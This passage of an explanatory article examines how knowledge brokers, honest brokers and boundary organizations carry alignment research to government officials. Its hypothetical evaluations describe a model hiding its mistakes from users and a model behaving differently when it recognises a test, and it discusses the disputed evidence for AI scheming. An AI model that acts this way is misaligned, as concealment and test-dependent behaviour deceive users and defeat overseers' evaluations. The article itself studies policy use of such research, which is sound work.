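# Knowledge brokers and boundary organizations between AI alignment research and government policy

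## Why do alignment researchers and officials need someone between them?

A knowledge broker is a person or organization that moves knowledge between those who produce it and those who might use it. A boundary organization does similar work, operating between science and politics and answering to both. In AI policy, these intermediaries include state institutes that test advanced AI models, expert panels that review the evidence for governments, and think tanks. Much of what they pass on comes from alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and detecting when they do not.

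Social scientists began to study the gap between research and government in the 1970s, when governments were neglecting social science research. Their best-known explanation, the two-communities theory, is that research goes unused because researchers and policymakers have different values, rewards and languages. The evidence for and against this theory comes mostly from what civil servants in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia have said about academic research, so it applies to alignment research only as far as the two cases are alike.

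### What researchers produce and what officials need

Alignment researchers publish papers on experiments with existing models and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They also reason from theory, and from the behaviour of present models, about what more capable models, not yet built, might do.

To make a decision by a deadline, an official needs an option her department can carry out and a reason she can defend in public. The US National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) treats policymaking as a form of argument, in which officials give reasons for acting and science provides evidence for some of them. The reasons concern interests and values as well as whether a measure will work. Even a sound finding is of little use to an official if it bears on none of these reasons.

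Suppose an evaluation finds that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available) hides a mistake from its user in 4 of 100 runs of an artificial office task. The researcher can say how the rate varies with the instructions, and will probably add that the setting was contrived. An official drafting a rule on AI in hospitals wants to know whether 4 in 100 is a lot, whether it would happen on a ward, and what the rule should require. The official can't get these answers directly from the experiment, and no experiment could settle some of them, because how much risk to accept is a question of values.

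Government officials often complain about the timing of academic research. Newman, Cherney and Head (2016) interviewed 126 Australian public servants for *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*. A state treasury official said it was hard to get quick analysis from academics, whose timetables did not match her own. Another interviewee imagined academics promising an answer about hospitals in two years' time and asked who "gives a damn". An official in indigenous affairs said that researchers had spent years on good work without changing policy, partly because governments think in electoral cycles of three to four years.

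Researchers and officials are also rewarded for different things. The same Australian project surveyed researchers in the social and behavioural sciences who had won at least one national grant. According to Research to Action's *Bridging the research–policy gap* (2019), 612 of the 1,950 researchers approached replied, and they rated refereed journals as the most important place to present and discuss research. Ferguson, Head and colleagues (2014), who ran the project, report that this is because building relationships with officials takes time, translating results takes effort, and universities give little credit for either. Civil servants seek promotion and politicians seek re-election, and academic citations do little to help them get either.

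Researchers and officials also talk differently and accept different kinds of proof. Researchers make probabilistic statements where policymakers prefer certain ones, as the National Research Council observes, and they tend to add complexity where a politician wants a plain lesson that leads to action. To show the difference in proof, the council gives the example of a school district deciding whether to open a charter school, a publicly funded school that runs itself. A national comparison of charter and ordinary schools may be excellent research, but the district wants to know how one school would do under its own conditions. Alignment research adds another difficulty because some of its technical terms, such as "deception" and "goal", are everyday words that an official will naturally read in their everyday sense.

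Officials are fairly clear about the form in which they want research. For Policy@Manchester's *Sir Humphrey and the professors* (2014), Colin and Carole Talbot surveyed senior British civil servants on what they wanted from academics. Scott (2015) reports in *Political Scientists and the Policy Community* that, for first contact, 79% preferred a briefing or report, 61% media coverage of academic work, and 55% professional journals. Scott, who ran a think tank in Queensland, adds that academics in Britain and Australia generally have no interest in writing "pre-digested" material. Somebody else therefore has to write it, or an academic has to do so and set back their career somewhat.

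### Caplan's two communities

Nathan Caplan, an American social scientist, named the theory in 1979. He borrowed the idea from C. P. Snow, the novelist and physicist who had written twenty years earlier about the "two cultures" of the humanities and the natural sciences. Caplan described policymakers as "action-oriented, practical persons concerned with obvious and immediate issues" and social scientists as concerned with "pure" science and esoteric questions. He thought these were ingrained cultural traits and the main reason government gets less from research than it could.

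Caplan drew on 204 interviews with senior US government executives about how they used social science. About 90% of the uses they reported concerned minor administrative matters, and about 10% concerned national questions. Yet 82% of the executives could name a policy they traced to social science, though they could rarely name the source.

The first result, in which social science looks marginal, is consistent with the second, in which it looks pervasive, because officials use research in two ways. *Instrumental use* means applying a specific finding to a specific decision. It suits minor administrative matters, because the question is narrow, one manager can often settle it, and a single study may tip the choice. *Conceptual use* means that research changes how officials understand a problem, without settling any one decision. On a national question, many people with interests to protect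 have to agree, and no single reader of a study has the power to act on it. These people are more likely to encounter an idea that has circulated for years and is no longer linked to its author, which would explain why the executives remembered the policy and forgot the source.

One weakness of that reading is that nobody can check the memory of an executive who credits social science in general but names no study, and some of the 82% may have answered out of politeness. But other work points in the same direction. Newman and his co-authors cite Carol Weiss, a sociologist of research use, who found from interviews with 155 officials in American mental health agencies that instrumental use was rare, particularly when the issue was complex, the consequences were uncertain and many people were making the decision. The National Research Council reports that programmes funded on the strength of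 demonstrated effectiveness received about $1.2 billion of a $670 billion federal budget for nonmilitary discretionary programmes in fiscal 2011, or less than 0.2%.

AI policy meets Weiss's three conditions fairly well, so alignment research probably influences it mostly through concepts. A regulator who makes a licence conditional on an evaluation score is using a test instrumentally. A minister who comes to doubt that good behaviour under test guarantees good behaviour afterwards is using a whole line of research conceptually, possibly without having read any of it. Conceptual influence is hard to trace, and Weiss warned that many of the ideas that spread this way are partial, oversimplified or wrong. The slow spread of research into government, she wrote, might come to resemble "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment.

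Weiss also described *tactical use*, in which people use research to support or attack an existing proposal. In the Australian interviews, an official in a state education department described "policy-based evidence", in which a paper that supports the chosen position gets adopted and a whole body of work against it disappears. An economist who had worked in a state treasury said that by the time his colleagues learned what the policy was, they were being asked for information to support it. The council's committee was more forgiving of this than most scientists are, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore evidence altogether, and over time that leaves more room for science in the debate.

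Caplan warned that more contact alone would not solve the problems between researchers and officials. In his theory, each group has its own rewards and standards, and meeting does not change them. After a useful afternoon at the ministry, an academic still needs to publish a journal article, and the official still needs an answer by Friday. This implies that introductions are the easy part of an intermediary's job. Trials of brokering can test whether the harder parts change decisions, but most of these trials come from fields other than AI.

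### Metaphor or theory?

William Dunn in 1980 and Matthias Wingens in 1990 both called the two-communities idea a metaphor. The word was not always a criticism. Newman and his co-authors count Wingens among the theory's critics but cite Dunn alongside Caplan as one of the people who set it out. Still, the word points to a real objection, because a theory of research use should explain why one department uses research and another does not. The National Research Council found that the two-communities literature had instead produced two long lists of faults. In one, researchers choose irrelevant topics, deliver late and write obscurely. In the other, policymakers fail to put their aims in researchable terms, have little incentive to use science and do not take the time to understand it. The framework does not explain which of these faults matters most, how they interact, or whether they hold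 everywhere. The committee concluded that the idea had helped people understand the two sides' expectations and their trouble communicating, but had not explained research use.

Newman, Cherney and Head tested the theory with a survey. Between November 2011 and March 2013, their team at the University of Queensland sent an electronic questionnaire to public servants in 21 departments and agencies of the Australian national government and the governments of Queensland, Victoria and New South Wales. They aimed it at staff with policy-relevant jobs in human services, adapted many of the questions from a Canadian survey, and received 2,084 completed forms. Alongside the survey, the team conducted 126 interviews of about an hour each with senior and highly experienced staff. The table gives the main results. Ferguson and colleagues reported the last result, which comes from the same survey.

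| Public servants who said that they... | Share |
|---|---|
| drew on academic research in a document in the past 12 months | over 60% |
| used bibliographic databases as well as general search engines | 58% |
| always or usually had difficulty getting full texts | 30% |
| always or usually adapted academic research to inform policy | 28% |
| saw university research regularly influence changes in their unit's policies | 16% |

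On questions with a five-point scale from "always" to "never", such as how often they received relevant research or cited it, officials' average answer was close to the middle. Newman and colleagues argue that if researchers and officials were two separate communities, the answers would have bunched at the low end. They conclude that officials range from those who rarely use research to those who rely on it. One interviewee from a state community services department called research "absolutely critical" to her work.

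The survey counts against the picture of researchers and officials as two groups with no working contact. It doesn't contradict Caplan's own findings, because the executives he studied used research too. Its averages are also hard to interpret, since a score in the middle of the scale could mean that all officials use research sometimes, or that some use it often and others never. The paper acknowledges that averages hide this spread. It also concedes that the academic focus on publishing may work against policy influence, which was half of the original claim.

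The sample may also overrepresent officials who use research, since people who like research are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Many agencies would not release staff lists, so managers passed the questionnaire on, and the team could not calculate a proper response rate. Newman and colleagues reply that research users were still a minority of respondents, so self-selection had not necessarily changed the overall result. That is a fair defence of their finding that research use is modest, but a weaker defence of their case against the two-communities theory, because a surplus of research users would make officials look closer to academia than they are.

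Most of the public servants in the table could get hold of research and had recently put some of it into a document, but only about one in six saw it regularly influence changes in policy. Access is a smaller obstacle than complaints about paywalls suggest. Research more often loses its influence later, when somebody has to turn a paper into advice and that advice has to compete with everything else. On average, the respondents agreed that budgets drive policy in their departments and that urgent daily business comes before long-term thinking. Ferguson and colleagues also report that almost half of them thought academics made too little effort to initiate contact or spread their findings, and lacked the skill to explain them.

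*Revisiting The 'Two Communities' Metaphor of Research Utilisation* (Newman, 2014) refines the theory by using the same data to compare officials who said they used research with those who said they did not. The users were more likely to hold postgraduate degrees and to have worked in a university. This is a correlation, and people who like research may also be more likely to pursue postgraduate degrees, but it fits the idea that research reaches officials through people who have worked in both academia and government.

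The second refinement concerns the policy side, which Caplan treated as one group, although civil servants and politicians have different jobs. A senior official in the federal education department told the interviewers that elected politicians are there to deliver what they were elected to deliver, and that this does not have to rest on evidence. She saw no conflict in that. Newman and colleagues suggest treating the political and administrative levels as separate communities. On that view, an intermediary who persuades a department still has to persuade the politicians.

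Despite these criticisms, the cultural explanation survives in a revised form called "community dissonance theory". It is one of four theories compared with policymakers' own accounts in a publication from the William T. Grant Foundation, an American funder of work on research use. The theory still attributes the neglect of research to a cultural disconnect between researchers and policymakers, and it treats the lack of trust between them as part of what needs explaining.

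### Where alignment departs from the model

Few alignment researchers fit Caplan's description of a researcher who works at a university, publishes slowly in refereed journals and has little to do with industry. The fullest account of how they work and publish is Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalistic article based on interviews with people in and around the field. The article is critical of the field even though Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the field's research.

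Speed is the first difference. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers generally post their papers on preprint servers before peer review. Some alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong, a discussion forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where existing members vouch for new ones. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were busy and didn't want to write them.

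So the Australian officials' most common complaint, that research comes too late, applies less here. New results may instead appear faster than a department can absorb them. An official also loses the signal of journal acceptance, which shows outsiders that a few competent strangers have read a paper and approved it. She can cite that when someone challenges her reasons. A forum post with fifty admiring comments is much weaker support, even if the comments are better than most referees' reports.

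Alignment research loses less by skipping peer review than medicine would, because peer review in computer science is in poor condition. Transformer describes overworked academics handing their reviews to ChatGPT, often enough that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, extended its statement on publication ethics to condemn the practice. According to the same account, the forums host quick, detailed discussion that traditional venues rarely offer. However, they do not provide scrutiny from people with no stake in the field's assumptions.

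That gap matters most where researchers dispute the evidence, as they do over "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. A team of researchers quoted in Transformer compared the study of scheming to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists hoping to find language in chimpanzees read too much into the animals' behaviour. The team wrote that most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI was near, and that people worried about rogue AI may over-interpret what they see. These critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. An official who consults researchers about scheming will get different answers depending on whom she asks, and the two-communities theory, which puts all researchers on one side, doesn't help her choose between them.

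The largest difference is that AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, whereas in the Australian surveys universities held it and the puzzle was why officials did not use it. The companies form a third community, rewarded by revenue, a lead over competitors, and a good reputation with customers and regulators. They also own the models that alignment researchers study. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, which no university can match, and outsiders cannot examine the internals of the leading models. Krueger says that many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry to work on the most advanced systems, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

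Developers also decide what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Researchers learned to avoid projects that they didn't expect to pass review. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and concern one company, so they don't establish how OpenAI's rivals behave. But any company that sells the product it studies has some incentive to avoid publishing unflattering findings.

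Caplan described officials failing to use research that already existed, a problem a broker could in principle solve by reading widely and writing well. A broker between alignment researchers and the state has a different task, because some relevant findings may never leave the company and some experiments may never happen. Even a careful summary of the published literature can therefore be limited to what developers chose to release. Learning more requires access to the models, which developers mostly control, even when a government institute is asking.

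The ties between people are also closer than in Caplan's picture. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has a founder and several researchers who came from the companies that build them. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, and later led safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. In Newman's Australian data, officials who had worked in a university tended to use research more. The same should hold in AI, because an official who has trained models will understand an evaluation better than one who has not. But if the official gained that experience at a company whose products they may now have to judge, it creates at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, even where people handle it in good faith, as Transformer's sources generally thought they did.

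## What does a knowledge broker do, and how does it differ from an advocate?

A knowledge broker helps people find and use research, while an advocate tries to bring about a particular decision. The two jobs overlap because a broker has to choose which research to pass on and can favor research that supports the policy it prefers. An official can look at an adviser's tasks and ties to tell which role the adviser is playing, but the best guide is how the adviser changes the official's list of options.

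### The tasks of a broker

*Knowledge brokering* (Ward, House and Hamer, 2009) describes three models of a knowledge broker's work, drawn from earlier writing on the subject. A *knowledge manager* helps people create, spread and use research. A *linkage agent* brings the producers and users of research together. A *capacity builder* trains users to find and use research themselves.

An official drafting a rule on AI in hospitals might read that a model hides its mistakes in 4 of 100 test runs. A knowledge manager would read the other evaluations of this behaviour and summarize them for her in two pages. A linkage agent would arrange for her to spend an hour with the researcher who ran the test. A capacity builder would teach her team what to ask about any evaluation, such as how many runs it included and who chose the tasks. Training takes time to show results, but it is still useful after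 the broker has left.

Ward and colleagues also planned a field study in which one person acted as the broker for three teams in a British mental health trust. One team wanted to measure outcomes routinely across its service, another wanted to design a new service, and the third wanted to advise colleagues on offering psychological therapies. The broker would first help each team refine its question, then find and summarise evidence, look for suitable experts, mediate between them and the team, and teach the team to search for evidence on its own. The researchers expected her to repeat this cycle several times as new questions came up. Their paper is a study plan, so it describes what a broker does but doesn't show that brokering works.

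Refining the question may be the most useful of these tasks in AI policy. A broker could split the official's question of whether 4 in 100 is a lot into two questions. The first is how often ward staff would catch a hidden mistake, which research might show. The second is how many uncaught mistakes to accept, which the department has to decide.

*The Rise of the Knowledge Broker* (Meyer, 2010) argues that brokers also produce something new, which it calls "brokered knowledge". A broker takes research apart and reassembles it to be useful in a particular place at a particular time. The two pages on hospitals might combine a test result, a ward's staffing figures and a clause from existing law. That combination doesn't appear in the researcher's original paper, so the official can't check it just by reading the paper. If the two pages leave out that the test was artificial, the broker is responsible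 for the mistake.

Meyer also claimed that brokering makes knowledge more "robust". A reviewer disagreed in *The Rise of the Knowledge Broker*, published by Research Impact, a network of universities that promotes brokering. The reviewer argued that summarising or translating research never makes it more robust, and that brokers are most valuable when they create relationships in which researchers and users produce knowledge together. The reviewer is right about a summary of one evaluation, which can't be better supported than the evaluation itself. But a broker who compares five evaluations and finds that four agree has learned something that none of them could show alone.

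### Five positions between two parties

Other researchers define brokers by their position. Gould and Fernandez (1989), in *Structures of Mediation*, considered the simplest case, in which information passes from A through B to C. B is the broker, and B's role depends on which of the three belong to the same group. There are only five ways to sort three people into groups, so there are five roles. The table defines them, as does Chaudhary and Warner's *Introduction to Social Network Research*, which also calls the consultant the "itinerant" broker. Each AI example shows one plausible route for information that fits the definition. One example involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises officials.

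| Role of B | Who shares a group | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A, B and C | The AI Alignment Forum carries a result from one alignment researcher to another |
| Gatekeeper | B and C | AISI passes an outside researcher's result to a British minister |
| Representative | A and B | OpenAI's policy staff present the company's research to officials |
| Consultant | A and C | METR's published work carries testing methods from one AI company to another |
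| Liaison | None of them | Transformer's journalists report researchers' findings to readers in government |

*What Makes a Broker a Broker?*, a William T. Grant Foundation piece by the directors of a Michigan research project on schools, argues that a broker's position affects which tasks come easily. Gatekeepers are well placed to filter information because they speak the same language as the people receiving it. Liaisons belong to neither side and can specialise in summarising and translating. Representatives are well placed to advocate because they share the source's goals and have direct contact with the intended user. On this account, advocacy is one of the tasks brokers perform, and the one in which they insert themselves most. OpenAI's policy staff, for example, have both a reason to favour their employer and access to the officials who might regulate it.

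The directors admit that position and task match only loosely, and that the same person can be a gatekeeper one day and a representative the next. The labels also depend on how an analyst draws the groups. When AISI briefs a minister, it is a gatekeeper if its staff count as government officials, but a representative if they count as researchers because they run experiments. Transformer, whose main funder also supports alignment research, is a liaison only if that connection doesn't place it in the researchers' group.

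Analysts can also find brokers by counting how often each member of a network lies on a path between two others. LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns against reading intention into these counts, because even a random division into groups will produce brokers. Gould and Fernandez therefore devised a statistical test that compares the counts with those expected by chance. In the textbook's example of ten organizations that exchange information, two did most of the connecting. Neither had a pattern of roles very different from chance, though the network was too small to support a firm conclusion.

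Even a real broker in a good position may achieve little. *Joining the dots*, a study of nutrition policy in Australia, found that one broker was very well placed in the network, yet the federal government had adopted few nutrition policies. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the broker's other priorities, decision-makers' beliefs and pressure from the food industry. They also suggest direct access to decision-makers may matter more than a position linking other people.

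### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, classified experts by how they treat an official's choices. An adviser's tasks and position cannot settle whether they are brokering or advocating, since an advocate can also write summaries and arrange meetings. Pielke developed the scheme in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007) and summarises its four roles, which he calls ideal types, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*.

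He illustrates the four roles with a visitor who asks where to eat, as recounted in a critical review in American Scientist (2008). A *pure scientist* tells the visitor what makes a healthy diet. A *science arbiter* answers the visitor's factual questions, like a hotel concierge. An *issue advocate* steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An *honest broker* describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose.

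The roles are easier to compare when all four advisers start from the same evidence. In an invented example, researchers test a frontier model and find that in 12% of runs it appears to recognise the test and behaves differently. A minister has to decide whether benefits offices may use the model to answer claimants' letters, and she asks for advice.

| Role | What the adviser does | What the adviser tells the minister |
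|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Reports the finding and stays out of the decision | "In 12% of runs, the model appeared to recognise the test and behaved differently." |
| Science arbiter | Answers the minister's factual questions | "You asked whether the test scores predict how the model will treat claimants, and this result makes them a less reliable guide." |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one choice | "You should refuse to approve the model until its developer has fixed this." |
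| Honest broker | Sets out the choices and their consequences | "You could approve the model, have staff check every letter, order more tests or refuse, and these are the costs and risks of each." |

The pure scientist's answer is accurate but does little to help the minister decide. The arbiter's answer is more useful, but only if she knew what to ask. The advocate saves her time but has her consider only one option, while the honest broker gives her more to read and leaves the decision to her. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) quotes a definition from the book, in which the honest broker tries to expand, or at least clarify, the scope of choice so that the decision-maker can narrow it according to her own values.

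An honest broker therefore has a narrower role than a knowledge broker. A company's policy staff can do every task on Ward's list and still be issue advocates. Pielke does not object to that if they are open about it. He considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and says it is the role people most often take when they bring their expertise to a decision.

He does object to *stealth issue advocacy*, in which an expert presents a policy preference as a scientific finding. In the invented case, one stealth advocate might tell the minister, "The science shows that this model is unsafe to approve." Another might describe the same experiment and say, "The science gives no reason for delay, because there was no such problem in 88% of runs." Either conclusion depends on views about how much harm the different behaviour could do, how much harm is acceptable, and what claimants would lose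 by waiting, none of which the experiment measured. The minister can disagree with these views if an advocate states them openly, but if a stealth advocate leaves them out, a minister who disagrees appears to be rejecting science.

The *American Scientist* reviewer notes that some stealth advocates fail to admit their advocacy even to themselves. Pielke thinks experts who call themselves "science communicators" without considering which of the roles they are playing are especially likely to become stealth advocates. Stealth advocacy can also start before anyone writes a recommendation. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Pielke accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of slipping assumptions into its analysis.

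Which role suits a decision depends partly on whether people disagree about facts or values. Pielke asks readers to imagine fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to survive, so information about where and when it will strike largely settles what they should do. If they instead have to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of information will bring them to agree. The minister's decision involves both facts and values. Nobody wants a model that treats claimants badly when no one is testing it, and more experiments could show how likely the model is to do that. But people who agreed on the likelihood could still disagree about how long claimants should wait for a safer system.

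### Is honest brokering possible?

One objection to Pielke's ideal is that an adviser can't draw up a list of options without making value judgements. The honest broker in the table gave the minister four choices, but the minister could also have banned such models across government, hired more staff to answer the letters, or made the developer pay for any harm. An adviser who leaves these out has narrowed the decision without arguing for anything. Pielke often compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show people where they could go without recommending where they should. The comparison partly supports the objection, because somebody has to decide which flights a website shows and in what order.

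The *American Scientist* reviewer traces the problem to the evidence itself, writing that scholars of science and technology have shown that collecting and organising information already involves values. In the invented experiment, the researchers had to decide what counted as different behaviour. They might get 12% if they counted every change in tone, but 2% if they counted only wrong answers to claimants. This choice affects how alarming the problem looks before the honest broker has listed any options.

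This objection rules out perfect neutrality, but an adviser can still be more or less neutral. A minister given four options and their costs has more freedom than one given a single recommendation, even if someone else chose the four. An adviser can also say how she made the list and ask people who disagree with her to add to it. The reviewer similarly proposes that experts should be "honest brokers of scientific alternatives", who disclose the limits of their information and how uncertain they are. An adviser who followed this proposal would tell the minister that the figure could be 12% or 2%, depending on what counts as different.

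A second objection is that officials are sometimes better off with fewer options. The reviewer cites Britain's 1984 Warnock report, which set a 14-day limit for state-regulated experiments on human embryos. People who disagreed deeply about embryos found this politically acceptable, and a longer list of options might only have prolonged the dispute. The reviewer also defends the climate scientists whom Pielke criticised for supporting the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, too enthusiastically. A treaty changes over time and keeps countries talking, so supporting it could keep other options open.

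Both examples count against using the honest broker as a model for every adviser. Pielke doesn't quite claim that it is one, since he says that a good system needs people in all four roles and that honest brokers can be unnecessary when rival advocates already cover the available choices. Warnock's committee published its recommendation, so people could see where it had drawn the line and argue about it. Its success supports open recommendations by a trusted group, but not advisers hiding their preferences.

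Neutrality is hardest to defend when the danger is very large. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether scientists who fear that inaction on climate change endangers society have a moral obligation to promote policies that follow from their findings. Some alignment researchers could ask the same about powerful AI. If they are right about the risk, an adviser who calmly lists "do nothing" beside three other options appears to be wasting time in an emergency.

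But the people in the auditorium agree that a tornado is coming, or can soon find out, whereas researchers disagree about how close dangerous AI is and whether present experiments are good evidence of it. An adviser who abandons neutrality because the danger is obvious has therefore taken a side in a scientific dispute. She may be right to do so, since agreement could take too long. But the Breakthrough Institute points out that scientists who become more visible in politics risk undermining their authority. Officials could then take an AI adviser's next warning less seriously.

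In Pielke's scheme, such an adviser has two honest choices. She can advocate openly, stating how likely she thinks the disaster is and why she would accept the downsides of preventing it. Or she can list the options and state their consequences bluntly, including the possible deaths if the government does nothing. The list doesn't have to make the options look equally good. She has a strong reason to speak when the stakes are high, but disguising a preference as a finding would leave the minister to make a very important decision without knowing which parts of the advice are evidence.

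Adler describes an honest broker as having no stake in the outcome, but few real intermediaries meet that condition. *Knowledge Brokers at the Science-Policy interface*, by Bortolus, Hewitt and colleagues, identifies seven groups of brokers in biosecurity and environmental management. Professional societies lobby for their members, industrial organizations protect companies, and consultants work mainly for fees, usually under confidential contracts. Think tanks and campaigning organizations often combine research with advocacy. The other groups are universities and research institutes, expert groups set up by governments, and Indigenous organizations. The researchers based the list largely on their own experience and workshops, and they don't claim it is complete. Still, it suggests that an official will learn more by asking what stake each adviser has than by looking for an adviser without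 one.

### The strain on individual brokers

Pielke thinks it is very difficult for one person to be a science arbiter or an honest broker on a highly political question. Experts often disagree about what the science says and what governments could do, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. To advise the minister well on her benefits offices, one person would have to understand the experiment, benefits law, the cost of checking letters and the developer's plans. Pielke prefers committees for this work, ideally authoritative and well connected to policymakers.

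Individual brokers face difficulties even without political conflict. Kislov, Wilson and Boaden (2017), in *The "dark side" of knowledge brokering*, describe three kinds of tension in health care. A broker's tasks compete with each other, so reviewing evidence leaves less time to work with the people who are supposed to use it. Brokers also have to reconcile different kinds of knowledge, such as a published trial and a nurse's experience of her own ward. And they stand between two groups without fully belonging to either, which Meyer calls "double peripherality". In AI, a researcher who becomes a broker may publish less and lose standing with other researchers, while officials may still treat her as an outsider.

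The Research Impact reviewer points out that an introduction can take years to affect a decision, and by then the broker's part in it is invisible. That makes it hard to evaluate brokers or argue for paying them. The job can also be too large for one person. The broker in Ward's study served three teams, kept a journal for each, and studied her own work.

Relying on one broker is risky for the officials as well. *Tapping into the power of coproduction and knowledge mobilisation*, a study of local health and care services, notes that this reliance makes the whole process depend on one person's skills, networks and preferences. If a ministry's only link to alignment research is one former researcher, it will hear mostly from the people she knows and trusts, and it may hear from nobody once she takes another job. Kislov and colleagues conclude that health services should stop depending on individual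 brokers and treat brokering as collective work that organizations support. An organization can employ one person who understands the experiments and another who understands the ministry, and keep its contacts when either leaves.

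## What is a boundary organization, and what keeps it trusted on both sides?

An organization that takes over a broker's job can lose the trust of either side. Officials may suspect it of lobbying for scientists, and scientists may suspect it of finding evidence for whatever the government has already decided. David Guston, an American scholar of science policy, used the concept of a boundary organization to explain how some organizations keep the trust of both sides. He built on two earlier ideas, boundary work and boundary objects.

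### Boundary work

Philosophers have long disagreed about what separates science from other activities. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked instead how scientists draw the line in public and what they gain from it. *Boundary work* is his term for the effort to draw and defend a line between science and something else, such as religion, engineering or politics.

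Scientists draw the line between science and non-science in different places for different purposes. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more public support for science. He presented science as a source of useful facts when arguing against the clergy, but as pure theory when arguing against engineers, whom many Britons credited with the Industrial Revolution.

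Gieryn also examined a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which is closer to the kind of advice governments get about AI. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that openly published American research was helping the Soviet Union build weapons. That August, the Department of Defense had blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a conference on optical engineering. An academy panel argued against such controls by separating science from technology. It said that university scientists produce basic knowledge, which had contributed very little to Soviet military strength. But the panel linked science to technology elsewhere in the report when it wanted government support, arguing that basic research was essential to American technology and pointing out that federal funding for universities had levelled off.

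Basic research can be remote from weapons today and useful to industry later, so Gieryn did not accuse the panel of bad faith. Alignment researchers could likewise move the line between technical and political questions without lying. For example, a researcher might call the acceptable rate of hidden mistakes a political question when an official asks her to defend a number, and a technical one when the official proposes a number she dislikes.

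Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, describe the dangers of separating science and policy too much or too little. If scientists and officials never mix, scientists learn little about practical problems and contribute little to solving them. If nothing separates the two groups, people may see the science as politics and the politicians as mouthpieces for experts.

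### Boundary objects

A boundary object is something that two groups can each use for their own purposes. Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, using the early history of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment limits where species live. He needed specimens from amateur collectors, trappers and farmers, money from the heir to a shipping and sugar fortune, and support from a university that wanted to serve its state. They could all work with him without sharing his theories.

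They shared objects, such as maps. The amateur collectors' maps of California showed campsites, trails and good places to find animals. The biologists' maps had the same outline but used shading to mark ecological "life zones". Star and Griesemer argue that a boundary object has to be flexible enough to suit each group and robust enough for everyone to recognise it as the same thing. They distinguish four types, each with a plausible counterpart in AI policy.

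| Type of object | At the museum | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed collection that people use for different purposes | The library of specimens | A shared database of evaluation results |
| Ideal type: a description vague enough to fit many cases | The concept of a species | The category "frontier model" |
| Coincident boundaries: the same outline with different contents | The two kinds of map | One named model, which researchers describe by its behaviour and officials by where the public encounters it |
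| Standardized form: a common way to record information | The form collectors filled in for each animal | A template for reporting an evaluation |

Grinnell's instructions explained how to record an animal but not why the record mattered to ecologists, so amateurs could supply usable data without learning any ecology. A reporting template could similarly help an official compare two AI models without knowing how to build either.

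A shared object can also cause trouble because each group depends on it for something different. Suppose a health department approves only models that hide their mistakes in fewer than 5 of 100 test runs, and one model passes with 4. A researcher then improves the test, and the same model hides its mistakes in 9 runs. The better measure helps the researcher, but it leaves a health official with a model on the wards that breaks the department's rule, even though the model hasn't changed. The new result alone doesn't settle whether to keep the old test, change the limit or withdraw the model, so the researcher and the official have to agree on what to do.

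### Guston's three criteria

Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, point out that boundary objects work only while people on both sides consent to use them. A boundary organization is supposed to give the cooperation a firmer base. In the workshop report, Guston sets out three criteria for one:

1. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create and use boundary objects. It does the same for "standardized packages", such as model contracts for joint research, which change how both groups work.
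2. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It works at the frontier between science and politics, with distinct lines of accountability to each.

In the hospital example, a boundary organization could own the test, bring the researcher and the official together before anyone revised it, and give the department time to reconsider its limit. A skilled knowledge broker could do much of this too, but may not be accountable to both sides. Such accountability gives researchers and officials each some way to object and be heard, such as a seat on the board or control over part of the budget.

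Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, presents these organizations as a way to stabilise boundary work, because a boundary that anyone can move may threaten values and interests that people care about. He uses principal-agent theory to explain where the stability comes from.

### Why two principals might be better than one

A principal delegates a task, and an agent carries it out. Suppose a ministry (the principal) pays an office (the agent) to test AI models. Before signing the contract, the ministry can't be sure how competent the office is or whose side its staff are on. This is *hidden information*, which economists call adverse selection. After signing, the ministry can't easily see whether the office ran demanding tests or easy ones. This is *hidden behavior*, or moral hazard.

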